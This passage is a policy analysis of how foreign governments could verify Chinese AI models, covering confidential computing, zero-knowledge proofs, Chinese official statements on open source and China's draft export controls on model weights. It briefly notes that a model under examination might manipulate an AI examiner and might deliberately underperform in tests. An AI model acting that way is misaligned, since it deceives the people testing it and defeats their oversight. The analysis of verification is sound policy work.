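The equipment would be cheap by industry standards. K3's weights alone, stored at 8 bits each, would fill 35 Nvidia H100 chips, which hold 80 gigabytes apiece. Five servers with eight chips each would leave some memory for the calculations. These 40 chips would cost $1.2 million at the $30,000 per chip that Baker and colleagues cite. Long tests with many agents running at once would need more chips, and the guards and inspections would add to the cost.

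A shared facility is also the best confidential method for open-ended research between rivals. The verifier could retrain the model, read its activations or search it for hidden triggers without removing the weights from the facility. But Baker and colleagues list building such clusters as an open challenge, and Scher and Thiergart include mutually trusted data centres among the projects governments would have to start early.

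### Confidential computing with attestation

Confidential computing uses a chip's security features to do some of the guards' work. The developer and the verifier first agree on a test program and inspect its code. The developer then encrypts the weights and the verifier encrypts its questions, so that only the agreed program on a particular chip can read them. The chip runs the program and signs the results. Its signed statement of what software and data it used, called an attestation, can include the hash of the weights.

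If this works, the verifier gets answers without seeing the weights or revealing its questions to the developer. The program must also limit its output, since a verifier could otherwise write questions that extract more information than the two sides agreed to share. Baker and colleagues suggest returning only a pass or fail result, or letting the verifier run the model but not read individual weights.

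Both sides must trust the chip, its manufacturer and the secrecy of its private key. Anyone who extracted the key could sign a false result. This is a serious problem between the United States and China, because American companies (Nvidia and Google) and a Chinese company (Huawei) design such features. The country that hosts the chip can also attack it physically, and Scher and Thiergart note that Nvidia did not design its version to withstand advanced physical attacks.

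UK AISI has piloted the method with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for work on private data. Baker and colleagues report that the pilot ran confidential safety tests. The pilot shows that a government institute and a company can cooperate in this way, but neither was trying to cheat the other. Baker and colleagues expect that capable attackers could break the current versions. Intel counted 55 flaws discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's technology for confidential computing and related functions, and in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security chip that had a high security rating. Some products have become harder to break, however. Hackers once routinely removed the restrictions on iPhones, but the publicly known methods now work only on phones with outdated software.

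Model size was another obstacle. According to Scher and Thiergart, the feature worked on only one H100 at a time in November 2024. One H100 can hold at most 80 billion weights at 8 bits each, and DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion. Nvidia advertises encrypted links between chips in its later Blackwell generation, so this limit is probably out of date, but the doubts about security remain.

A test requires only a few secure chips, but proving which model customers are using requires secure chips in every server that runs it. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost about $120 billion if existing chips turned out to be too insecure. Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of matching a tested model to a deployed one as medium, and think it would take one to four years to develop. They call the problem nearly solved in theory for basic tests.

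Confidential computing is less suitable for exploratory work, because the developer must approve the program in advance. To get around this, Scher and Thiergart propose that both sides build an AI system they trust to examine the weights, try different tests and report only its conclusion. They estimate that this would also take one to four years. But a system capable enough to do the job might not be trustworthy, and the model under examination might manipulate it.

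### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the developer would prove that it knows weights *W* and a random string *r* such that

*H*(*r*, *W*) = *c* and *f*W(*x*) = *y*,

where *f*W(*x*) is the model's output for question *x*. The verifier learns that the committed model gave answer *y*, but learns nothing more about the weights.

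Such proofs are possible because checking a calculation can be much easier than doing it. Suppose that someone claims that the product of two large tables of numbers, *A* and *B*, is *C*. Instead of multiplying them again, a checker can pick a random list of numbers *v* and test whether

*A*(*Bv*) = *Cv*.

This takes far fewer operations. If all the arithmetic is modulo a large prime *p*, a wrong *C* passes the test with probability at most 1/*p*. A language model's computation consists mostly of such multiplications. A zero-knowledge proof applies checks like this to numbers that the developer has committed to but keeps hidden.

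The verifier needs to trust only the mathematics and the software that checks the proof, not any chip or guard. But the developer has to do a great deal of extra computing. Sun, Li and Zhang reported in *zkLLM* (2024) that their system could prove one run of a model with 13 billion weits in under 15 minutes. At close to 15 minutes each, 1,000 proofs would take about ten days if produced one after another. DeepSeek V4 Pro uses nearly four times as many weights for each token, so its proofs would probably take several times as long on the same equipment. Such delays might be acceptable for a few hundred short questions, but hardly for agents that process millions of tokens per task.

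The method also requires the developer to run the model, so the developer sees every question and the verifier can't reuse its private tests. Faster computers won't remove this drawback. Proofs also work with whole numbers, so the developer must first convert the model to slightly different arithmetic and prove results about that version. For now, proofs are better suited to spot checks, such as showing that a customer's answer came from the tested model, than to a full safety assessment.

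### Models that nobody declares

All of these methods start with a model the developer has declared. If Moonshot had given a verifier access, it could have shown them the unrestricted version of K3.1 Pro as well as the weakened one it published. But it could also have chosen not to declare the unrestricted version, and every hash and signature for the weakened one would still have been valid.

To find undeclared models, inspectors would have to account for the developer's computing power. Baker and colleagues propose comparing the declared work with everything the chips could have done. Scher and Thiergart illustrate the difficulty with a company that reports a training run of 10^25 operations when its chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. The extra operations could be repeated calculations, which are often used to save memory, or a second training run half as large as the first. Intelligence agencies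 might notice a secret model from its effects on the economy or the armed forces, but Scher and Thiergart think the agencies could easily miss one used only for AI research or cyber operations.

Secure access doesn't stop a model from deliberately underperforming in tests, either. Scher and Thiergart think this may be impossible to rule out for sufficiently advanced systems.

| | Publication | Hosted access | On-site inspection | Attested computing |
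|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who learns what | Anyone can examine the weights | Testers see answers; the host can see their questions | Approved evaluators see what the developer allows; others read a report | Both sides see only the agreed results |
| Reproducibility | Anyone with enough chips can rerun a test | Testers can rerun it while the host keeps the same model available | Only people with access can rerun it | The parties can rerun the program on weights with the same hash |
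| Recall | Impossible | The host can withdraw the model | The developer can end the access | The developer can refuse to decrypt the weights again |
| Misuse risk | High for a dangerous model, since users can remove its safeguards | Lower; the host can filter requests and ban users | Low; few people can use the model | Low; the agreed program limits its use |
| Theft risk | None, because the weights are already public | Weights stay with the host, but users can train other models on the answers | Evaluators might leak secrets | Depends on flaws in the chips |
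| Unreleased models | Not covered | Only those the developer offers | Only those the developer declares | Only those the developer declares |

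## How the Chinese government presents open-source AI

A rival's examiners can see unpublished weights only if the host country consents. Publishing weights requires less of a government, which only has to let its companies do it. China's government actively encourages open-source AI and gives several reasons in its main statements on the subject, but letting other states check China's capabilities is not one of them.

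### Four official texts

Xi Jinping announced the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023) at a forum on China's Belt and Road programme in October 2023. The initiative calls on countries to share AI knowledge and make the technology publicly available. Within days, China's ambassador to the UN sent the text to the Secretary-General with the *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*. The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025), released at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, discusses open-source communities in more detail.

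Both texts address foreign governments. A month after the second, China's State Council (2025) issued *Opinions of the State Council*, which tells ministries and provinces how to carry out its "AI+" plan for spreading AI through the economy. The Council wants universities, for example, to give students course credit for open-source work. The fourth statement, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, is Xi's (2026) speech at the World AI Conference on 17 July 2026.

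| Text | On openness | On control |
|---|---|---|
| Initiative, October 2023 | AI available "under open-source terms" | AI that "always remains under human control" |
| Action Plan, July 2025 | Open-source communities across borders | Open flow of "non-sensitive technology resources" |
| "AI+" plan, August 2025 | "Open-source and accessible" technology (开源可及) | "Safe, reliable, and controllable" development |
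| Xi's speech, July 2026 | "Open source and openness" (开源开放) | Measures against loss of control (失控) |

The Action Plan does not define "non-sensitive", so Beijing could withhold a model that is good at hacking and still comply with the plan's wording. The plan also encourages developers to share documentation for their programming interfaces, which helps people use a hosted model but doesn't give them its weights.

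### What Beijing expects from openness

China's most general claim is that AI develops faster and more cheaply when countries share it. The Action Plan presents open sharing as a way to lower the barriers to innovation and avoid paying for the same work twice. The State Council calls AI an "international public good". That description fits published weights, which one country can use without leaving less for others, much better than it fits computing power. A country without chips can do little with a large model.

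A second claim is that openness helps poorer countries. Xi was most specific about helping these countries, but none of his promises involved model weights. He offered developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, cooperation centres with six groups of states (including the African Union), and a Chinese weather-warning system for 30 countries. He expressed support for open source without giving any figures or dates.

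Beijing also presents openness as resistance to monopoly. It opposes "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" in the same paragraph of the 2023 Initiative that calls for open source. *China launches Global AI Governance Initiative, offering an open approach* (2023), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, contrasts China's open approach with an American "blockade". After Xi's 2026 speech, Jiang Tianjiao, a scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, wrote that AI should be a public resource and not a means for a few countries to compete and monopolise. American companies keep their best models closed, so a free Chinese alternative gives this argument some force.

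### The dispute over "open source and openness"

Xi's phrase 开源开放 (*kaiyuan kaifang*) combines the word for open source with a general word for openness that Chinese leaders also use for their country's economic opening to the world. None of the four texts uses a term for open weights, though Chinese has one (权重开放). According to Cheung and Wang, the legal scholars Zhang Huibin and Xu Lei used it in the title of a June 2026 article.

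Many journalists took Xi to mean AI models. Quartz (2026) reported that he had presented China as the leading advocate of open-source AI. The timing supports this reading, since Moonshot announced Kimi K3 the day before the speech and Alibaba announced two days after it that Qwen-3.8 would be open. In DigiChina's *Forum* on the speech, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China concluded that Beijing was not ready to abandon open source, despite its concerns about safety.

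Others think the phrase is much broader. Alex Colville, who writes ASPI's newsletter on Chinese AI, traces it to China's 2017 AI development plan, which predates large language models, as does *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster 2026). Colville adds that the state news agency Xinhua used it in March 2026 when writing about chip designs. It also describes a whole "ecosystem" in an industrial policy translated by CSET, *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*.

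Colville thinks the phrase is vague enough for Beijing to withhold its most advanced models without contradicting Xi. Webster points out that the second of Xi's four points was about security and control, and that a Chinese regulation on generative AI commits the state to giving development and security equal emphasis. He thinks the government supports open models but has not decided how to balance the two aims.

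These analysts disagree less than they seem to. Schaefer also expected more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies may publish. Xi probably had published models in mind, among other things, but he made no promise about any particular model or level of capability. The export rules that China drafted in October 2026 are therefore compatible with his speech.

The model releases Beijing has allowed are better evidence of its policy than slogans are. Webster notes that the government could have stopped the releases of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so it evidently did not consider their risks unacceptable.

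### Safety, trust and foreign inspection

None of the four texts claims that open models let other countries measure Chinese capabilities or check whether China keeps an agreement. Each has a passage about trust or testing that a reader hoping to find that claim might interpret that way.

In the 2023 Initiative, Beijing asks developers to build trustworthy AI that others can review, monitor and trace. This request is in a separate paragraph from the call for open source. It does not specify who would do the reviewing, so a Chinese regulator could satisfy it by examining a closed model in private.

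The Action Plan comes closest to proposing international testing. It proposes sharing information about safety risks and building platforms for the "mutual recognition" of safety assessments, through which one country would accept another's tests. But a country that did so would not need to repeat the tests on its own copy of a model. The plan also lists this proposal among ways to help developing countries, along with training and joint laboratories, and does not connect it with open models.

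The State Council uses the phrase "mutual trust" (互信) to describe the international effort to spread AI skills. It also calls for AI applications to be transparent, in a passage about hallucinations, biased algorithms and opaque models. It plans better capability tests to help developers improve their models.

Xi called for AI to be a "trusted tool for humanity" and for systems to monitor the technology and warn of risks. He didn't propose that countries monitor one another. He also objected to countries that apply the idea of national security too broadly or put their own security above that of others.

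The argument that open models spare rivals "blind trust" is therefore Loke and Casper's, not Beijing's. Foreign institutes can still test Chinese models, because they don't need China to agree with their reasons. But Beijing has never promised them this visibility, so it could end it without breaking a commitment to them. Foreign governments should also be wary of treating a Chinese release as a deliberate offer of inspection.

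Beijing may have good reason not to make such an offer. If it claimed that open models proved its good faith, other governments could ask why ByteDance's models are closed, or which models the Chinese armed forces use.

An explicit promise of transparency would look more like the "no-surprise rule" that Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, suggested to Gardels in *China's Open AI Models Are Advancing Its Global Soft Power*. China and the United States would each tell the other before training something completely new at the frontier of AI. Publishing a model afterwards, even the best one, would not satisfy that rule.

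### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China could also organise joint tests through a new institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos among them. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* also names Brazil, Serbia and Cuba.

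Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). That brings the total to at least 34.

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes the World AI Cooperation Organisation (WAICO) as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. The Standard's *World AI Cooperation Organisation launched with 29 countries signing in Shanghai* gives its aims as promoting cooperation and global governance, and keeping AI development beneficial, safe and fair. Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* reports that when China first proposed the organisation, foreign ministry official Ma Zhaoxu said it would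 start by drafting technical and ethical guidelines.

These descriptions of WAICO's tasks do not include testing models or monitoring members' AI programmes. WAICO might take on such work later, since guidelines can lead to compliance tests. For now it looks more like a way to distribute Chinese technology and influence common rules.

Cheung and Wang compare WAICO with the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China set up more than a decade ago to finance projects in developing countries. The bank has to approve and release money for each project, whereas WAICO's members can already download the models. Homeland Security Newswire warns that an institution that can distribute a resource can also ration it. WAICO could ration training, computing power or future models, but not weights its members have already downloaded.

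### Dependence and influence

In a November 2026 report, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China call open-weight distribution "a deliberate PRC strategy to expand global dependence". They cite the State Council's demand for "international influence" and researchers at a Chinese state academy who describe combining cheap technology exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". The committees add that leading Chinese developers are running large losses with state support, and that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms.

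The official texts partly support the charge. The State Council wants "internationally influential open-source projects" but doesn't mention dependence. The academy's researchers are more direct, but their statements are not government policy. Schaefer agrees with the committees that the popularity of Chinese models gives Beijing a rare chance to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology.

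The committees' comparison with Huawei is only partly convincing. American carriers bought the company's cheap network equipment despite official warnings, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. A carrier relies on its supplier for spare parts and updates, but a company that holds a model's weights can run and modify the model without the developer's help. The committees reply that people adapt and rename models and build them into other products, which makes them harder to trace than network equipment. That difficulty could well make Chinese models expensive to replace, but users would depend on China mainly for new versions, support and hosted services.

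Zhang Huibin, a law professor, argues that countries which adopt Chinese open models will "naturally accept" the technical standards and governance norms that come with them. He calls this "using technology to carry rules" (以技术带规则) and considers it more persuasive than exporting the rules alone. His article shows how one Chinese scholar justifies the policy, which may not be why officials adopted it.

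His argument is more plausible for technical standards than for political norms. Developers who build products around a Chinese model have to use its formats and tools, and may want their next model to be compatible. But open weights let them remove norms they don't like, as Perplexity did when it retrained DeepSeek-R1 to answer censored questions.

Cheung and Wang emphasize China's shortage of computing power more. In 2025 America's four biggest technology companies spent at least $350 billion on AI, while the comparable Chinese companies spent less than $40 billion. China can't match that spending, so it releases models for developers around the world to improve.

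This explanation is compatible with the accusation that China is fostering dependence, and in either case Beijing could stop supporting open models. China would need less outside help if it had plenty of chips, and it might start charging users or restricting what they get once enough of them depended on its models.

### Why other countries adopt Chinese models

Governments and companies abroad have reasons to use Chinese models whatever Beijing intends. NPR's *China's Xi calls for step up of global effort in AI* (2026) reports that Chinese open models are often cheaper than American ones and appeal especially to developing countries. Users can also adapt them to local languages and needs, as national projects in Singapore and Japan have done with Alibaba's Qwen.

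Security of supply matters too. Gardels reports that Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain and former chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, told an audience in Los Angeles that the White House had temporarily cut off foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5. In Ng's view, this made many governments want AI that nobody could take away from them. A government that chose a Chinese model for this reason would be trying to reduce its dependence on the United States.

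Ng also thinks the models spread Chinese values, for instance in how they answer a question about Tiananmen Square. In the DigiChina forum, Johanna Costigan expects China's offer to appeal to the many countries without leading AI laboratories. But she doubts that Beijing's respect for cultural diversity would extend to Taiwan, which is building its own language model to rely less on Chinese ones.

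### The American case for open models

The US government also combines public benefit with national advantage. A section of its AI Action Plan of July 2025 encourages open-source and open-weight AI, although the plan's overall stated goal is "winning the AI race", as the Open Source Initiative's *White House releases AI Action Plan, includes Open Source* points out. The White House argues that open models free start-ups from reliance on a single supplier, let organisations keep sensitive data to themselves and make rigorous academic research possible. It wants these models to be "founded on American values" and sees "geostrategic value" in them because they could become global standards.

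The House committees criticise Beijing for a similar ambition. The two governments differ more in how they describe the competition. Xi said that AI development should be a symphony and not one country's solo, while the White House says openly that it wants to win. The White House also lets developers decide whether to publish their models.

The American plan gives foreign open models a role in monitoring through its instructions to CAISI on Chinese models, but it doesn't present American open models as a way for Beijing to check on the United States. Each government encourages its own companies to publish models that the other can examine, but neither has offered this to the other as reassurance.

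## Export controls and other limits on future releases

China encourages its companies to publish AI models but has not promised other countries that the releases will continue. Foreign testers need new releases because their measurements soon go out of date, as CAISI's result for GLM-5.2 did within weeks. If Z.ai had then stopped publishing, testers would have kept their copies of GLM-5.2, but those copies would have become less useful every month for assessing the company.

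Voluntary releases could easily stop when foreign governments most want to examine a model, because developers have the strongest reasons to withhold one that has overtaken its rivals or is unusually dangerous. Political disputes can also interrupt releases. In 2020 Beijing added algorithms to its export-control list after the Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless the app sold its US assets, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

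A gap in releases would be hard to interpret from abroad. The developer might be short of chips, prefer to sell access, or have failed to get an export licence. Mondaq's *全球监管变局下中国科技企业出海合规*, a guide for Chinese technology companies, notes that the public cannot look up China's licensing decisions.

### Announcement 48

On 16 October 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement 48. It proposes 40 additions to the catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. Of the 23 additions in AI, six are bans and 17 are licence requirements, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal.

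The most important entry for open models covers the core technology of large models, including weights, source code and architecture. A company would need a licence to export this technology if the model meets any one of three conditions:

- Its training took at least 10^26 operations.
- It has at least two trillion weights.
- It ranks among the world's top ten at the time of export.

A Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times interpreted the draft differently, combining the size threshold with a requirement that the developer trained the model on "important data". China's cyberspace regulator broadly defines this as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public safety. On that reading, a model above the size threshold might need no licence if it was trained on other data.

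Bloomberg's reading is very probably wrong. Jincheng Tongda & Neal, Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) and ChinaTalk all treat the three conditions as alternatives, and Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (2026) reports that the South China Morning Post does too. Jincheng Tongda & Neal explain that important data is a separate ground for control with its own exclusions, and that a model which qualifies for those exclusions can still need a licence because of its size, computing or rank.

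One of those exclusions applies if important data makes up no more than 0.1 per cent of the training data, the model doesn't reproduce that data or substantially advance core technologies in the field, and the developer takes safety precautions. DeepSeek reported 14.8 trillion training tokens for V3, so if regulators count in tokens, a model trained on that much data could include up to 14.8 billion tokens of important data. The draft bans exports of models trained on "core data" altogether. Outsiders can't reconstruct a model's training data from its weights, so they couldn't check whether Beijing had a genuine reason for invoking the important data or core data rules.

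### Exemptions and interim registration

The draft exempts AI technology already in the public domain through an open-source release or an academic paper. Kimi K3's published weights therefore need no licence, but its successor would apparently need one because it would not be in the public domain until its developer published it.

The Commerce Ministry promises automatic licences for new open-source releases. It told reporters that companies could in most cases export a technology as soon as they had reported the export, according to IT之家. Under the normal procedure, which is much slower, a company applies to the provincial commerce authority before signing a contract, undergoes a technical review, and applies again after signing. An open release usually has no contract to review. Akin cautions that the government has not published all the details of the easier procedure.

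The controls do not cover hosted access, so a Chinese company could let foreigners use a restricted model through an app, website or programming interface without a licence. Installing the model on computers abroad would count as an export, although a company that used its own overseas cloud could get an automatic licence.

The licence rules are only a draft, but a temporary registration rule took effect on the day of the announcement. Companies must register before they export any of the 40 technologies, even if the export is already under way. They must give details of the company, the recipient, the destination, the technology and its use, and the expected value, according to 經濟通's *《中國要聞》商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026). These requirements suit a sale better than an open release, which has no particular recipient or destination and often no price. ChinaTalk found that the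 form also has a question about exports without a contract, and suggests that this may refer to open-sourcing. ChinaTalk knows of no earlier revision of the catalogue that came with interim registration, and thinks Beijing is gathering data to help it decide what to license.

Releases continued under the temporary rule. On 22 October, six days after the rule took effect, a state broadcaster's social media account said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed open-source releases and overseas licensing, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. In early November Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is well above the size threshold.

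The consultation closed on 15 November, but it is unclear what the ministries did next. Akin's article, dated 20 November, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), dated 3 December, still describe a proposal and report no final catalogue, but both appear to have been written before the deadline.

### Which models would need a licence

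The table shows how the three conditions would apply to four models if their developers had not yet published them. The computing column uses Epoch AI's estimates, as cited by ChinaTalk. By those estimates, every Chinese model released by 20 October was well below the threshold.

| Model | 10^26 operations? | Two trillion weights? | Global top ten? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | No | Yes, 2.8 trillion | Probably; it briefly led a ranking for front-end coding |
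| Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B | No | Yes, 2.4 trillion | Depends on the ranking |
| GLM-5.3 | No | No, about 750 billion | Probably; it came second on FrontierSWE |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | No | No | Depends on the ranking |

Chinese developers are likely to reach the size threshold long before the computing threshold, because they build mixture-of-experts models that use few of their weights for each token. The Qwen model's name indicates 95 billion active weights. By the 6*ND* rule, it would reach 10^26 operations only after training on

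10^26 / (6 × 95 × 10^9) ≈ 1.75 × 10^14 tokens,

or about 175 trillion. That is nearly 12 times what DeepSeek reported for V3. ChinaTalk counts only four Chinese models above two trillion weights, but in September Alibaba announced plans for models with 5 to 10 trillion. Unless the ministries raise the limit, it will soon cover many flagships.

The ranking condition is the hardest to predict. According to ChinaTalk, the draft mentions overall performance, specialised skills, worldwide usage, safety and training efficiency, but does not name a ranking organisation. A model might need a licence because it ranked tenth on one narrow test. This condition could also apply to a small model with an exceptional skill, such as GLM-5.3, which the other two conditions would not cover.

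### Whether the rule would hide the strongest models

The draft covers the models that foreign monitors most want to see, but as written it would not block access to most of them. If the ministry grants automatic licences for open releases as promised, testers could download a future Kimi flagship much as they downloaded K3. The early registrations suggest that Beijing intends to grant these licences, though registering an export is easier than getting a licence for it.

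Offensive cyber ability may be an exception. One of the proposed bans covers AI that generates malicious code and changes it to evade detection, if the system meets certain thresholds and can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. According to Akin, the easier procedure is available for restricted technologies, which excludes banned ones. It is unclear whether a general model with strong hacking skills would be banned. A cautious developer might weaken the public version, as Moonshot and Tencent did in the autumn.

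Because the draft excludes hosted services, it also gives companies a reason to keep their best models closed. A company that offers a model only through its website needs no licence and keeps the revenue. Foreign testers would then have only hosted access. Alibaba launched the closed Qwen4-Max the day after the consultation ended, but the timing is weak evidence of the draft's effect because Alibaba had kept earlier flagships closed too.

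Even a mild final rule would make it easier for Beijing to stop releases. Once companies need a licence, the ministry can delay a particular model without changing the law or criticising open source. Mondaq's *AI出海与出口管制* explains that under Article 20 of the Foreign Trade Law the ministry can also, with the State Council's approval, temporarily ban or restrict exports of technologies that are not in the catalogue. Foreign governments should therefore not assume that models below the thresholds will stay available.

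Beijing may also release models selectively. The ministry promised more help with exports that members of the World AI Cooperation Organization need for training, technology sharing and joint rule-making. Neither the United States nor Britain appears in published accounts of the organization's signatories. If China began licensing a model's weights to members only, CAISI and UK AISI would have to get a copy from a member, possibly in breach of the licence.

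### Tiered release in Chinese legal proposals

Chinese legal scholars were discussing limits on open models before the draft appeared. At a roundtable held by a court in May 2026, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers, as Cheung and Wang describe:

1. Developers would file a notice with regulators before publishing basic, general-purpose technology.
2. Frontier technology would need a security assessment and face export controls.
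3. Core technology that affects national security would stay closed, or developers would open it only to a limited extent under strict control.

Foreign testers would lose little in the first tier. In the second, they might get a model late or get a version the developer had changed to pass the assessment. In the third, they would get no model unless the "limited" release included them.

Huang Li, another scholar, proposes a negative list that would bar developers from publishing weights that would help someone synthesise parts of a chemical or biological weapon or find vulnerabilities in computer systems. Taken literally, the second ban would cover GLM-5.3 and perhaps any good coding model, since finding flaws is part of programming. The list would keep dangerous models away from criminals, but an agreement's monitors could no longer download a model to confirm that it has these abilities.

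A negative list could still give foreign governments some information if China published its decisions. A notice that regulators had barred a model because of its biological abilities would show that China had such a model, whereas a company that quietly keeps a model closed reveals nothing. Neither Chen nor Huang is reported to have proposed publishing the decisions.

By July, China's Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on the most advanced models. Officials at the meetings suggested treating leaks or theft of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law. A broadly defined offence might also deter employees from telling outsiders about unreleased models.

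### American restrictions

American restrictions on Chinese models would mostly affect who may use them, because Washington can't stop a Chinese company from publishing. The House committees' chairmen want to keep the models out of federal systems. CAISI is a federal body, so such a ban would need to exempt its testing. By July, according to Cheung and Wang, the discussion in Washington had moved towards banning open models by country of origin and requiring labels that state the country.

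Banning models by country of origin would not affect UK AISI's access, but it could discourage American universities and security companies from studying them and stop American hosts from offering them. It would also weaken a commercial reason for releasing weights, because Z.ai publishes its weights partly to reach Americans who would not accept its hosted service. Origin labels would do much less harm and might help testers trace models such as Ox Alpha, whose developer was at first anonymous.

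Testing models quickly, rather than limiting their release, would preserve visibility into them. Congress could set CAISI a deadline for publishing its results on Chinese models. Such a deadline might have prevented the delay in reporting on DeepSeek-R1. It would also let other governments compare CAISI's results with their own while a model was still new.

The United States has also restricted foreign access to American models, going further than China's draft. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before exporting its Mythos and Fable models or providing them to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes applying export controls to AI models and access to them as unprecedented. The department soon withdrew the order, according to a bulletin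 of 6 July from Shenzhen's Commerce Development Promotion Centre. While it was in force, Anthropic could not let a foreign institute test the models without a licence, even through a website.

| Measure | Status in late 2026 | What foreign testers could examine |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese licence, granted automatically | Draft | The weights |
| Chinese licence, refused | Possible under the draft | Hosted answers, if the company offers them |
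| Chen's top tier | Scholar's proposal | Nothing, or whatever a limited release allows |
| Huang's negative list | Scholar's proposal | Hosted answers at most, for listed models |
| US ban by country of origin | Under discussion | The weights; Americans might need an exemption |
| US order on Mythos and Fable | Withdrawn | Nothing without a licence |

### How an agreement could secure access

An agreement could make some of these voluntary choices mandatory. The easiest duty to accept would be advance notice of each flagship release, which Moonshot gave voluntarily for K3. Eric Schmidt's no-surprise rule would go further, since it would apply before training.

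Notice is more useful if foreign institutes can test the model during the notice period. The British and American institutes did this with K3, but only for selected cyber tests. CAISI's broader evaluation of GLM-5.2 ended 22 days after the release, so a notice period of about a month seems more realistic than two weeks. The agreement would also have to cover what happens after a bad result. If the developer then withheld the weights, the institutes could keep their access through a jointly guarded facility or another confidential arrangement.

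States might find it easier to publish older models. The Chinese draft would partly allow this, because a small model that fell out of the global top ten might no longer need a licence, and the ministry promises to remove outdated technologies from the catalogue. An agreement could go further and require developers to publish each flagship model after, say, a year.

A year-old model would be a poor guide to current ability. If the frontier rose by 50 points a month on CAISI's scale, the newest model would be 600 points ahead and would solve about 97 per cent of the tasks that the old one solved half the time. But delayed publication could help check earlier claims. When the developer first used the model, it would give other governments a hash of the weights and report its test results. A year later, anyone could check the published weights against the hash and rerun the tests, so a developer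 that had lied about the model would expect others to find out.

None of these duties would reveal a model that a developer never mentioned, so the agreement would also need a duty to declare unreleased models above some threshold. The verification scheme of Baker and colleagues starts with such declarations and checks them by accounting for the use of data centres and searching for hidden ones. Without these checks, a state could omit its most important model with little risk of detection.

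Each government would also have to keep its own export controls from blocking the tests. China's draft offers automatic licences for joint research that uses foreign resources and for work on international standards, and a shared testing programme might qualify as either. The United States would need a similar exemption, since an order like the one to Anthropic would keep Chinese testers out. Beijing would probably insist on equal access to closed American models before agreeing to keep its own companies' models visible.

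Either side could still leave the agreement. The Open Skies Treaty required six months' notice, and a similar clause would give testers time to finish their work on the latest models. It would also prevent a state from suddenly ending access when one of its companies finished a model the state wanted to hide.
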